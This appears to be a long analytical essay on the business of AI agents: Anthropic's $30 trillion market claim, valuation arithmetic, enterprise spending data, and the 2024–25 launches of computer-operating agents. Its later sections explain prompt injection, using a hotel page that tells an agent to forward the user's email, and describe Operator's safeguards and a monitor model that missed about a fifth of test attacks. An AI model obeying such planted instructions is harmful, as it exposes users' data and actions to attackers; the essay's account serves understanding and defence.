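In August 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market exceeded $30 trillion. A total addressable market is the yearly revenue a company would earn if it captured the whole market it says it serves. *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’* (Nolan, 2026) explained that Anthropic reportedly started from all the work that AI models could complete, whereas a software company would start from software spending. Alex Brunicki, a co-founder of the investment firm Backed VC, told Nolan that if Claude replaces human work end to end, its market is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

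Companies about to sell shares have made such claims before. In 2019 Uber put its market at $6 trillion by counting the miles people travel in all private cars and on public transport. Its 2024 revenue was about $44 billion, less than 1% of that figure. SpaceX claimed a $28.5 trillion market in 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* complained that each company had defined its market so broadly that the number no longer constrained anything.

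World output is about $120 trillion a year. If about half of that goes to workers, the world's pay comes to about $60 trillion, and the $30 trillion estimate of Anthropic's market is half of it. Much of that pay goes to nurses, builders, drivers and others whose work a language model can't do alone. The estimate therefore seems to require either that AI could do nearly all of the world's office work or that robots will be included.

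Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, on 26 October. In an earlier draft seen by Reuters, Anthropic said it expected AI to transform the economy more than industrialization, electricity and the internet had, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). In the filed version, Anthropic promised an "age of miracles", according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026).

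In the filing, the figure closest to the labour-budget argument is much smaller. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, and that these customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a company with $10 billion in yearly expenses would pay Anthropic less than $10 million a year. Total expenses include wages, so this comparison assumes, as Duesterhoeft did, that Anthropic can draw on the whole cost of running a business. Anthropic's share of customers' software budgets would be much larger, and its room for growth would look smaller by that measure.

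Some optimists based their case on software spending instead of wages. The technology analyst Ben Bajarin, whom Fried quotes, argued that Anthropic was still "so early" because businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on enterprise software. Anthropic reportedly hopes for close to $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade, which is 13% of Bajarin's figure and 0.7% of the $30 trillion labour budget. Sales on that scale would make Anthropic a very large software company without requiring it to replace any workers.

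### From wages to a company's value

An investor can get from a wage bill to the value of one company by multiplying five numbers. If agents came to do 10% of the work in Foundation Capital's $4.6 trillion, they would do work that now costs $460 billion in wages and fees. If customers paid 20% of the old cost, all sellers together would take in $92 billion a year. A company with 20% of those sales would take in $18.4 billion. At 20 times yearly revenue, about the multiple of expected revenue that investors paid for OpenAI in early 2025, it would be worth $368 billion.

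These assumptions are illustrative and were chosen to produce a figure near Anthropic's $350 billion valuation. They have humans keeping nine-tenths of the work, customers saving 80% on the rest, and rivals getting most of the sales. None of them sounds extravagant, which helps explain why the argument is persuasive. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Seller's yearly revenue | Value of the company |
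|---|---|---|
| None | $18.4 billion | $368 billion |
| Agents do 2% of the work, not 10% | $3.7 billion | $74 billion |
| Customers pay 2% of the old cost, not 20% | $1.8 billion | $37 billion |
| The company makes 5% of sales, not 20% | $4.6 billion | $92 billion |
| Investors pay 5 times revenue, not 20 | $18.4 billion | $92 billion |
| The market is software engineers' pay, $1 trillion | $4 billion | $80 billion |
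| The market is $30 trillion | $120 billion | $2.4 trillion |

If agents' work were priced at 2% of the old cost, the company would lose nine-tenths of its value, even if agents did as much work as before. With a $30 trillion market and everything else unchanged, the company would be worth $2.4 trillion. That matches the highest value some investors predicted for Anthropic once its shares began trading, according to Nolan.

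The multiple of 20 is questionable too. In October 1999, months before the dot-com crash, the 199 internet stocks that Morgan Stanley's Mary Meeker tracked were worth $450 billion on combined sales of $21 billion, or about 21 times sales. The calculation also treats future revenue as if the company already had it. If the $18.4 billion in revenue arrived five years from now and investors wanted a return of 15% a year, they should pay about half as much today, or $183 billion.

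A valuation based on a company's own sales rather than wages can depend just as heavily on its assumptions. In the investment newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) estimated what a buyer would earn over ten years after paying $2 trillion for Anthropic. It assumed that after the first year, Anthropic's revenue would grow as fast as that of Alphabet, Google's parent, did in its best ten years. If next year's revenue is near $82 billion, the buyer earns 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than the roughly 5% on a US government bond. If it is about $193 billion, the buyer earns 11.4% to 13.9% a year. Both revenue figures came from growth rates in Anthropic's recent history.

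### Would customers pay anything like a wage?

Critics first objected to the size of the $30 trillion figure. Fred Hickey, who edits an investment newsletter, called it an absurdity and pointed out that the entire US economy produces $32.5 trillion a year. The comparison is a little unfair, since Anthropic sells worldwide and a total addressable market isn't a sales forecast. Brunicki similarly said that professional investors would read the figure as a kind of mission statement and build their own models from contracts and near-term products. He worried more about small investors, who might take it literally.

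The number is too high even as a ceiling if it is based on current wages. An employer who paid as much for an agent as for the person it replaced would save nothing and have little reason to switch. The agent's price has to be lower, by an amount that depends on competition.

Suppose a clerk costs an employer $60,000 a year, and an agent that does the same work costs $3,000 to run. A company with the only such agent might charge $40,000. If three companies have equally good agents, each can win customers by undercutting the others, until the price approaches $3,000. The employer then gets nearly all the saving, though it may have to pass it on to its own customers if its competitors buy agents too. AI could therefore replace a huge amount of labour without earning its makers much money. This is the weakest point of the labour-budget thesis, because a seller can learn from the wage the most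 a customer might pay, but almost nothing about what rival sellers will charge.

If the price of finished work fell by 98%, as GPT-4's price did, and customers bought the same amount, the $368 billion company in the example would be worth about $7 billion. Customers might well buy more, as Sequoia expected with security tests, but they would have to buy fifty times as much to keep revenue level.

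So far, competition has not pushed Anthropic's prices down to its costs. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the company's filing, calculated that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. Such margins attract rivals, however, and Parekh expected OpenAI to compete on price.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, could lower prices further. Brunicki thought Anthropic's market share might come under pressure as companies adopted specialized models built on cheap open ones. By June 2026, some companies were already rethinking their AI spending and looking at cheaper models, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). In *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*, Garfinkle (2026) also saw a risk that AI would become a commodity, and was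 struck that Anthropic had spent over $3 billion on marketing in six months.

The usual argument that customers will pay extra for the best model when mistakes are expensive gets weaker if AI spending does replace wages. A company that spends less than 0.1% of its budget on Anthropic may not bother to look for savings there, but one that moved 10% of its budget from wages to AI would look very hard. Many of Anthropic's customers also pay by usage and have made no multi-year commitment, so they could leave quickly.

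Investors seem to have given the market estimate less weight than recent sales, roughly as Brunicki said professionals would. In August they expected Anthropic to seek a valuation of $2 trillion. By late October they expected $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). Anthropic's growth had slowed in the third quarter, while the world's wage bill had not shrunk between August and October.

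### Did the thesis steer developers?

Frontier developers had the idea of automating work before venture capital essays promoted it. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", and Anthropic's pitch came a year before Foundation Capital's estimate. Still, Anthropic was raising money on the promise of automated work well before it had a product that could do any, which favours the commercial explanation, though its founders may also have believed the pitch.

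Sequoia argued that the technology was changing the market. Its partners wrote that the change was happening "thanks to agentic reasoning" and cited OpenAI's o1, then a month old, as evidence. They also explained why o1 was better at some jobs than others. A developer can train a model to reason by scoring its answers, which is fairly easy for code, because a computer can run it to test whether it works, but much harder for the first draft of an essay or a travel itinerary.

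Foundation Capital's figures show sales and marketing staff earning slightly more in total than software engineers and data scientists. If the size of the wage bill had decided which agents worked first, sales agents should have done at least as well as coding agents. In 2025, however, agents succeeded mainly at programming, where computers could check the results. This test is rough, because engineers may have built what they wanted for themselves, but the order in which agents became useful fits differences in technical capability better than differences in wages.

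In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's core business plan in the filing as using AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if the plan failed. On this reading, replacing accountants would bring in money along the way but isn't the main goal.

The idea of valuing AI companies by the wages their agents could replace probably influenced how companies priced and described agents. OpenAI's reported price tiers were based on occupations, and its CEO, Sam Altman, called agents co-workers. A company that hopes to charge a fraction of a salary for an agent has good reason to compare it to an employee.

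Start-ups were less free to ignore the argument than OpenAI or Anthropic, because they needed money from the firms making it. A founder who had built a modest tool for salespeople could see that investors wanted products that would replace salespeople. Foundation Capital ended its essay by asking anyone building such products to get in touch.

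## What business customers asked for and paid for

In October 2024, when few companies had tried an agent, Salesforce began selling Agentforce, which lets businesses set up agents that answer customers' questions or follow up sales enquiries, using the records they already keep with Salesforce. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, wanted a billion agents running on it by the end of 2025. Also in October 2024, Microsoft said its customers would soon be able to build autonomous agents in Copilot Studio, and announced ten ready-made ones for jobs such as researching sales leads and checking on suppliers' deliveries.

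Businesses had wanted cheaper customer service for decades, so Salesforce and Microsoft were partly responding to real demand. But some of their reasons for selling agents had little to do with what customers were asking for.

### Why sellers wanted to charge by the conversation

Salesforce's revenue was growing by about 8% a year in mid-2024, down from 25% in its 2022 financial year, and shareholders wanted AI to bring in money. Charging per seat made that hard, because income from seats can't outgrow the number of employees. Microsoft had tried it with its Copilot assistant, at $30 a month per employee.

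Agentforce started at $2 per conversation. If a customer halved its support staff and the seller lost $5,000 a month in seat fees as a result, 2,500 agent conversations a month would replace that income, and any further conversations would add revenue.

A business that pays per conversation also pays when the agent fails. At $2 per conversation, an agent that solves half the problems and hands the rest to a person costs $4 for each problem solved, plus the wages of the people who handle the others. Sierra charges only for problems its agent resolves, so it earns nothing from failures and has to choose work that the agent mostly gets right. It also needs a result that both sides can recognize. Support requests usually have one, because the problem either goes away or the customer writes again. Success is much harder to judge when the agent's task is a marketing plan.

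Most software companies still charged by the seat. Ramp provides corporate cards and bill payment to more than 70,000 US businesses and studies what they buy. Its *Business Spending Report* (2026) found that 14% of traditional software vendors billed for an AI feature in the year to July 2026, and most of those charged only by the seat. But products billed by usage accounted for 36% of spending on such features, up from 24% a year earlier. The median business that paid by usage spent 10.6 times as much as one that paid only for seats. That gap helps explain the interest in usage pricing, although heavy users may have chosen those products, so a vendor couldn't expect to increase its income tenfold by switching.

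### What companies said and what they did

Salesforce had closed 5,000 deals for Agentforce by February 2025, but only about 3,000 of them were paid. At a logistics trade show in Las Vegas, a reporter for The Information counted at least ten companies selling agents for jobs ranging from choosing the box for a delivery to phoning trucking companies to negotiate rates. The executives they pitched were reluctant to trust software with such decisions.

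The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,993 people at all levels of their organizations in June and July 2025. It defined agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow. Sixty-two percent of respondents said their organizations were at least experimenting with agents, but only 23% were scaling them, according to *McKinsey report shows AI interest but slow scaling* (Mitchell, 2025). The other 39% were only running experiments or pilots. No more than 10% were scaling agents in any one function, such as IT or marketing, according to *The state of AI in 2025* (McKinsey, 2025).

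Some of those trials may not have involved agents at all. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, surveyed about 500 US decision-makers for *State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) and used a stricter definition, under which agents must plan, act and adapt. Only 16% of enterprise deployments met it, according to *Executive Summary*, an online digest of the findings. The rest, which Anthropic's engineers would have called workflows, followed a fixed sequence of steps or routed requests.

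In June 2025, Gartner accused vendors of "agent washing", or relabelling chatbots, assistants and older automation software as agents. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents really did. It forecast that businesses would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor control of risks. In a Gartner poll of 3,412 webinar attendees that January, only 19% said their organizations had invested significantly in agents, 42% said they had invested cautiously, and most of the rest were waiting or unsure.

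Gartner's forecast period ends in a year. Budgets have mostly risen since the forecast was made, but a company can cancel 40% of its projects and still increase its budget by spending more on the rest.

By mid-2026 more large companies had moved from trying agents to scaling them. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) repeated McKinsey's survey with 1,719 respondents. The share scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue but stayed at 22% at smaller ones. Sellers had been courting those smaller firms. Salesforce's *Top AI News of 2025* (2025) described 2025 as the year AI moved "from the lab to the line of business", and the company's most-read blog post that year was about AI for small businesses.

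Companies that did run agents mostly kept people involved in the agents' work. Bain, another consulting firm, surveyed 951 companies and found that 7% ran fully autonomous agents. In 38%, a person had to approve what the agent did, and in another 32%, a person stepped in when the agent met something it couldn't handle. Battery Ventures' *State of Enterprise Tech Spending* (2026) reports that only 5% of the 100 senior technology leaders surveyed expected fully autonomous systems. Bain thought the caution was right but saw a financial problem, because many companies had approved agents assuming full automation. If an agent was supposed to take over all of a team's cases but sends 40% of them back for approval, much of the expected saving disappears.

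### Where the money went

Menlo Ventures publishes some of the most detailed estimates of business spending on AI. It is an investor in Anthropic, so it gains if people believe that demand is strong. Its *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* estimated that annual spending on deploying AI had reached $177 billion by September 2026, 5.4 times the $33 billion of the year before. But its 2025 report had put that year's spending at $37 billion, which would make the 2026 figure 4.8 times as large.

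The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which has no such investment to protect, estimated from its own survey that US firms would spend $280 billion on AI in 2026, or roughly $2,000 per employee (Atlanta Fed, 2026). That makes Menlo's total believable, but it gives less support to Menlo's growth rate, because the bank's figure is only 50% more per employee than in 2025. The bank presumably counts older and broader kinds of AI spending that Menlo leaves out.

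Menlo figures cited in SaaStr's *So why are we talking so much about Cursor, Claude Code, etc?* show that individual departments spent $4 billion on AI for coding in 2025, or 55% of their AI spending. They spent $630 million on customer success, the category that includes support. By 2026, Menlo put coding at $34 billion, or 44% of a $77.3 billion market for AI applications, and chatbots at $25 billion.

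Menlo argues that money goes where agents can act, learn a workflow and verify the result. Coding fits this description well and chatbots fit it badly, because a computer can test code but not a memo. However, a person reads a chatbot's answer before using it, so someone still checks it. Programmers may also have bought coding agents first because they understood the product and could install it themselves.

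Payment records show a similar pattern. Kharazian (2026), Ramp's lead economist, reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026. Customer support accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. Ramp's measure covers subscriptions to models and coding agents, payments for model access and rented computing power, so the support figure may not include businesses that buy support agents from Salesforce or Sierra.

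The low starting point is still surprising, because Salesforce and Sierra had promoted support more heavily than any other use since 2024, and Ramp considers it one of the few categories in which a business can measure AI's effect directly, for example by counting resolved complaints. If measurable results were enough, support should have grown along with coding. Cost may have held it back, since Kharazian expects support departments to rely on cheap, fast models, and prices fell a good deal in 2026. Mistakes also matter more in support because the customer sees them immediately, whereas a programmer can catch a coding agent's error before anyone else sees it.

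### Complaints about cost

Uber limited its employees' use of AI in 2026 after spending its annual budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in four months, according to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026). Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect the spending with more useful features for customers, according to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown*.

Many such stories appeared around the beginning of June, just as Anthropic filed its first IPO papers. Altman called cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*. A consultant told Axios that an unnamed client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month.

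Uber's engineers evidently wanted the product. But Amazon had ranked employees by how much AI they used, and some ran throwaway tasks to move up the ranking until the company shut it down. Some of the demand that sellers saw in 2026 therefore came from managers who wanted their staff to be seen using AI.

The bills grew because usage rose faster than prices fell. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Fortune (2026) reported that Bain analysts found token costs halved in the year to December 2025 while the number of tokens used grew by 450%. Together, those changes make a bill 2.75 times as large. Agents add to the volume because the model usually has to reread the results of earlier steps at each new step. Customers on fixed subscriptions hadn't seen the effect directly, and many were shocked by what heavy use cost when GitHub moved its coding assistant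 to usage-based billing.

Savings were smaller than planned. Bain surveyed 951 companies, each with more than $100 million in revenue, and finished in April 2026, according to The Star's *AI savings misses should make executives uncomfortable* (2026). Among those that had measured their savings, about 40% had cut costs by 10% or less, though only a quarter had aimed that low. Axios reported the 40% as a share of all the companies surveyed, which overstates how many are known to have fallen short. Bain asked about automation in general, so the shortfall can't be attributed to agents alone.

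Even so, 90% of the companies were increasing their budgets, and 44% planned to pay for new AI with savings from earlier automation. *Survey Says* (Goering, Witte and Elsner, 2026) reports that 94% of respondents to Battery Ventures' survey had no consistent company-wide way to measure returns. Many businesses were clearly buying AI because they expected returns. Sellers, competitors and, in some companies, employees who liked the tools had encouraged that expectation. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 80% of respondents thought AI had made them more productive, but only 37% saw any effect on their organization's operating profit.

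Palazzolo reported in *It’s Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren’t Biting* that large customers were renegotiating their annual contracts with model developers by the autumn. Contracts were also getting shorter. Respondents told Battery Ventures that 55% of enterprise contracts had historically lasted 25 to 36 months, but only 25% did in early 2026.

Falling prices can explain much of this. The average price that Ramp's customers paid for a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026). A company that had fixed its price in March would have been paying 69% more than the September average, and would have wanted a new contract no matter how useful it found its agents. The heaviest spenders cut their spending per employee by 9.7% in August, but by October they were spending more than before the cut.

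### Who spends, and when

Two claims about this spending spread through the press in the autumn. Both are based on Ramp's data and are narrower than the headlines suggested.

The first claim was that 1% of companies account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Kharazian does give that figure, but it covers only the business revenue in Ramp's records and excludes consumers who pay for ChatGPT. The research firm SemiAnalysis considers Ramp's customers far more interested in technology than most companies. Another data firm, YipitData, calculated that the top 1% of Anthropic's customers supplied 46% of its revenue in August, up from 25% a year earlier, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The two estimates differ widely, but in both, revenue is heavily concentrated among a few customers. Ramp's figures for monthly AI spending per employee also drop steeply from the top spenders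 to the rest.

| Businesses on Ramp | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | $7,976 | $10,200 |
| Top 10% | $650 | $801 |
| Median | $11.95 | $16.32 |

In October the top group spent 625 times as much per employee as the median business, which paid less than the price of one ordinary ChatGPT subscription.

The biggest spenders are largely technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital. Ramp notes that venture firms influence the companies they own to use the latest tools, so investors created some of this demand. An investor's money can also pass from one company it backs to another. Wallstreetcn describes how the investment firm Coatue helped lead a funding round for the maker of Cursor, a coding product that runs partly on Claude, and three months later helped lead one for Anthropic. Cursor's payments to Anthropic then supported the value of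 Coatue's investment in Anthropic. Cursor also has paying customers, so Coatue's money was not the only source of those payments.

The second claim was that agents are missing from the spending data. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Kharazian and his colleague Stevens (2026) looked at which days businesses used their tokens. Agents working around the clock would use a seventh of their tokens (14.3%) on Sundays. The actual share was 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as for card purchases. They concluded that employees start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

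One reader of Kharazian's newsletter reasonably objected that customers' questions arrive mostly on weekdays, so an agent that answered every one of them alone would still be busiest from Monday to Friday. The mix of businesses may also have changed. Kharazian had warned in *Cracks in the AI Thesis* that Ramp's sample for token use leans towards technology firms. If more companies outside technology have joined the sample since, their use would follow the ordinary working week.

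Either way, the figures measure supervision and leave out some agent use. A programmer who starts a coding agent on Tuesday morning and checks its work that afternoon adds nothing to Sunday's total. Agents account for 80% of all tokens on OpenRouter, a service through which developers use hundreds of models, according to Menlo Ventures, an OpenRouter investor. The share among businesses generally is probably lower, because OpenRouter's users are developers.

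### What came first

Sellers marketed general business agents before there was much demand for them. Salesforce and Microsoft announced theirs in autumn 2024, but most interested companies were still experimenting in mid-2025, and large companies did not begin to scale agents in significant numbers until 2026. Sellers did a lot to create that demand, and their need for AI revenue explains the timing of the announcements better than existing customer demand does.

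In coding, however, businesses were paying for AI help before anyone declared a year of agents. Menlo put their spending at $4 billion in 2025, about seven times the previous year's figure, so they had already spent more than half a billion dollars in 2024. Much of that went on assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. Customers kept paying as these assistants turned into agents.

The largest increase came after the models improved. Agent traffic on OpenRouter tripled in the week after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and overtook human traffic in February 2026, after two more releases from Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of the first week's rise must have come from curiosity, but agent traffic has grown 37-fold since February. By then vendors had been promoting agents for over a year without a similar response. If they had waited for customers to ask, sales and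 support agents would probably have reached the market later, while coding agents would probably have arrived at about the same time.

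## Rival launches of agents that operate a computer

Between 22 October 2024 and 23 January 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each presented an agent that could operate a web browser or a whole computer. OpenAI, which launched last, had been working on such agents since at least February 2024. The close timing suggests that the companies launched in response to one another, but this pressure may have affected only when OpenAI released its agent, not its decision to build one.

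### How a model operates a computer

In computer use, an agent uses a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard in place of a person. It runs the same loop as any other agent, except that at each step the model receives a screenshot and responds with a click or typing. The next screenshot shows the result, such as an open menu or no change, and the model chooses its next action.

To click a button, the model has to work out how many pixels across and down to move the cursor. Language models are often bad at counting, so Claude needed special training for this, according to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*. Anthropic trained it on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, with no internet access. The skill carried over to other software faster than the researchers had expected, but it was still far from reliable. Because the model sees a series of screenshots,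 it can miss a notification that appears and vanishes between them. During recorded demonstrations, Claude once accidentally stopped the recording and lost the footage, and another time left a programming task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

Agents more often use other software through an API, which someone has to build for each program. A model that works from the screen can in principle use anything a person can, including old office software that has no API, but working this way is slow. In *OpenAI's "Operator" is here to slowly take over your computer*, Keegan (2025) noted that one of OpenAI's demonstrations took 152 steps to complete a grammar quiz.

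### From Anthropic's beta to ChatGPT Agent

Anthropic released computer use to developers as a public beta on 22 October 2024. *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* (Willison, 2024) explained that Anthropic supplied only the model and developers had to provide the computer. The early users were software companies and other businesses with their own engineers. Replit was using Claude to test apps while its own agent built them, according to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024).

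Google followed in December with Project Mariner, an experimental extension for its Chrome browser that it gave only to "trusted testers". Mariner could act only in the browser tab the user had open, and it asked before buying anything. In Google's demonstration, it took almost 12 minutes to find contact details for four companies, according to Engadget's *Jarvis, Google's web-browsing AI, is now officially known as Project Mariner*.

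On 23 January 2025 OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that used a browser running on OpenAI's servers, so customers only had to open a website and type a request. At first it was open only to US subscribers paying $200 a month. Bajwa (2025) reported in *OpenAI unveils tool to automate web tasks as AI agents take center-stage* that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, had launched an Android assistant earlier the same day that could book restaurants and hail rides. In July OpenAI combined Operator with its research agent to make ChatGPT Agent, which most of its early users soon stopped using. The new agent could also run commands in a terminal and read web pages as plain text, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*.

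Anthropic and OpenAI tested their agents on OSWorld, a set of tasks on ordinary operating systems such as Windows and Ubuntu. One task is to download the remaining lecture notes from a course website into an open folder without changing the file names. Google reported a result on WebVoyager, which consists mostly of fairly simple tasks on live websites such as Amazon and Google Maps. The table shows the results each developer reported at launch.

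| Agent | Launch | Who could use it | OSWorld (humans: 72.4%) | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computer use | October 2024 | Any developer, through the API | 14.9%, or 22.0% with more steps | – |
| Google's Project Mariner | December 2024 | Trusted testers | – | 83.5% |
| OpenAI's Operator | January 2025 | US subscribers at $200 a month | 38.1% | 87.0% |

OpenAI's lead over Anthropic on OSWorld is better measured against Anthropic's score of 22.0%, because both models did better with more steps. OpenAI also moved the dock, the bar of program icons, to the right side of the screen after finding that this improved results, according to its *CUA eval extra information* (2025). OpenAI's model scored 31.3% on a later version of the test with a limit of 50 steps, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*.

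The averages combine very different results on individual tasks. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reports that Operator created a shopping list correctly in ten attempts out of ten but found a suitable house on a property website in only three. When asked to find a London concert hall, it succeeded three times out of ten, rising to eight when the user did some of the work by spelling out the hours and mentioning the website's filters.

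Scores have risen since then. In December 2025 Simular (2025), a company that makes computer-using agents, announced a score of 72.6% on OSWorld, just above the human score of 72.36%. Its system ran several agents on each task and picked the best attempt. By August 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% on the later version, according to Yutori's leaderboard. Researchers have since moved to a harder test, OSWorld 2.0. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% on it with credit for partly finished tasks and 41.7% without, according to the results site Steel.dev, though Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for that run. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 with partial credit and took about 40 minutes per task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

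### Why OpenAI held Operator back

OpenAI's leaders told staff on 13 November 2024 that Operator would come out in January, according to a Bloomberg article republished by TechCentral. In early January The Information reported that OpenAI had delayed the launch over safety concerns about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads so that the system follows them.

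A user might ask an agent to book a hotel whose page contains a line telling AI systems to open the user's email and forward the latest message. A person would ignore the line, but the model receives the page and the user's request as one input and cannot reliably tell which to follow. A chatbot fooled by the line would give the user a strange answer, whereas an agent logged in to the user's email could forward the message.

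The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly launching ChatGPT's first browser agent "Operator" this week* (2024) reported that OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba had recently criticized Anthropic for releasing its agent without proper safeguards, saying OpenAI would have received "tons of hate" for doing the same.

Zaremba worked for a competitor, and his criticism was only partly fair. Anthropic had trained Claude to resist such attacks, using test sets it built for the purpose. In a model card passage quoted by Willison, it also advised developers to run the agent on a separate virtual machine, keep sensitive data away from it, limit the websites it could visit and have a person supervise sensitive tasks. But this advice left most of the protection to customers, who could ignore it. Willison wrote in *Introducing Operator* that Anthropic's agent "fell victim to prompt injection attack at the first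 hurdle".

The reported delay is hard to reconcile with Operator's release in January, the month OpenAI's leaders had named in November. OpenAI may have originally hoped to release it earlier, or the delay may have lasted only a few weeks. Dataconomy's *OpenAI Operator might take over your PC soon* (2025) described safety testing as one reason for the product's long development, which would fit an earlier target.

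### Launching with the problem unsolved

Sixteen days after The Decoder relayed the report of a delay, OpenAI launched Operator without having solved prompt injection. In the system card, which describes the model's risks and safeguards, the company called defence against such attacks "still an open research problem" and said it expected attackers to invent new ones.

OpenAI also disclosed that Operator made a consequential mistake in 13 of 100 test tasks. Keegan's examples include emailing the wrong person and setting the wrong date for a reminder to take medicine. OpenAI said its safeguards cut the rate by about 90%, which leaves a little over one task in a hundred. At that rate, someone who gave Operator ten tasks a week would see a serious mistake about every eight weeks.

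The safeguards included several ways of limiting what Operator could do:

- Before placing an order or sending an email, it asked the user to confirm. In OpenAI's tests it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have.
- It handed control to the user for logins, payment details and the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.
- It refused banking transactions and could not open many gambling sites or shops selling drugs or guns.
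- On email and other sensitive sites, it worked only while the user watched.
- A second model monitored the screen and paused the task if anything looked suspicious.

Most of these measures limit the damage after an attack has fooled the model, and they make the agent less convenient to use. Keegan thought users would probably spend more time supervising Operator than it would take to do the task themselves.

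The monitoring model was the main defence against prompt injection. In May, when OpenAI replaced Operator's first model, it reported that without the monitor, the January model had fallen for 23% of the attacks in its test and the successor fell for 20% (OpenAI, 2025). At launch, OpenAI had reported more reassuringly that the model recognized all but one of the attacks in an early internal session. The two results come from different tests, but the 23% figure better explains why the company wanted more time. Even a low failure rate gives limited protection, because an attacker can try many wordings and keep the one that works.

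Willison doubted that the monitor would hold up once outsiders began testing it. The monitor also stopped Operator over text that was probably harmless. Within days Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, shared a screenshot of Operator pausing because a page contained the words "I can assist with any user request".

OpenAI built more protection into Operator than Anthropic had built into its own product. It needed to, because its customers were consumers who could not be expected to set up a virtual machine. It also released Operator to a small group first, "to ensure a safe and iterative rollout", as quoted in The Star's *OpenAI unveils 'Operator' agent that handles web tasks* (2025).

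### Who started when

In February 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI was developing software that could take over a user's device, according to *OpenAI developing software that operates devices, automates tasks* (Gomes and Sriram, 2024). That was more than eight months before Anthropic's launch, so OpenAI did not get the idea from it. *OpenAI's Next Act* described two systems in development, one for business programs such as accounting software and one for tasks on the web. The second sounds a lot like Operator, which came out almost a year later.

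Google had also begun before Anthropic's launch. Four days after that launch, The Information described a Google project called Jarvis, which could read screenshots and operate Chrome, and which Google might present in December, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reportedly developing new AI that can automate web browsing tasks* (2024). Four days is too short a time to start such a project, and probably too short to set its schedule. By 6 November Google had accidentally put an internal version in Chrome's extension store, where people could download it but apparently couldn't get it to work, according to Android Authority's *Google's secret tool that browses the web for you* (2024). Google presented Jarvis in December as planned, renamed Project Mariner.

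Anthropic has said that its work on computer use took "a great deal of trial and error", but not when it began. Anthropic and Google could have read about OpenAI's plans in February 2024 and had months to respond, so one company may have influenced another's decision to build. Pichai, however, wrote in *Introducing Gemini 2.0* in December 2024 that Google had spent the past year investing in models that could take action for users. That puts the start around the end of 2023, so OpenAI's plans are unlikely to fully explain Google's decision. Researchers had also spent years trying to make software that operates a screen before any of these products appeared.

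The companies' models had also become capable of the work at about the same time. An agent of this kind has to read a screen and plan a series of steps, and models had recently improved at both. Business executives told Reuters in December 2024 that step-by-step reasoning, as in OpenAI's o1, could make agents possible after years of failure. Google's and OpenAI's results on WebVoyager, published in successive months, were only 3.5 percentage points apart. On OSWorld, the best system before Claude had scored 7.8%, so a product launched much before autumn 2024 would have failed at more than nine in ten tasks.

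Bloomberg suggested another shared cause, which was that OpenAI and its competitors were getting diminishing returns from expensive efforts to build more advanced models and needed something else to justify the spending. Altman wrote on Reddit in October 2024 that models would keep improving but that agents would feel like "the next giant breakthrough". If every developer faced the same problem, commercial pressure could have pushed them all towards agents at once without their copying each other.

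### What set the date

The case that a rival influenced OpenAI is stronger for Operator's release date. OpenAI's leaders told staff about the January date 22 days after Anthropic's launch, and no technical breakthrough explains the timing. Prompt injection was unsolved both when OpenAI was holding Operator back and when it launched. In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model comparable to o1, Altman said openly that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", so the company did sometimes move dates because of competitors.

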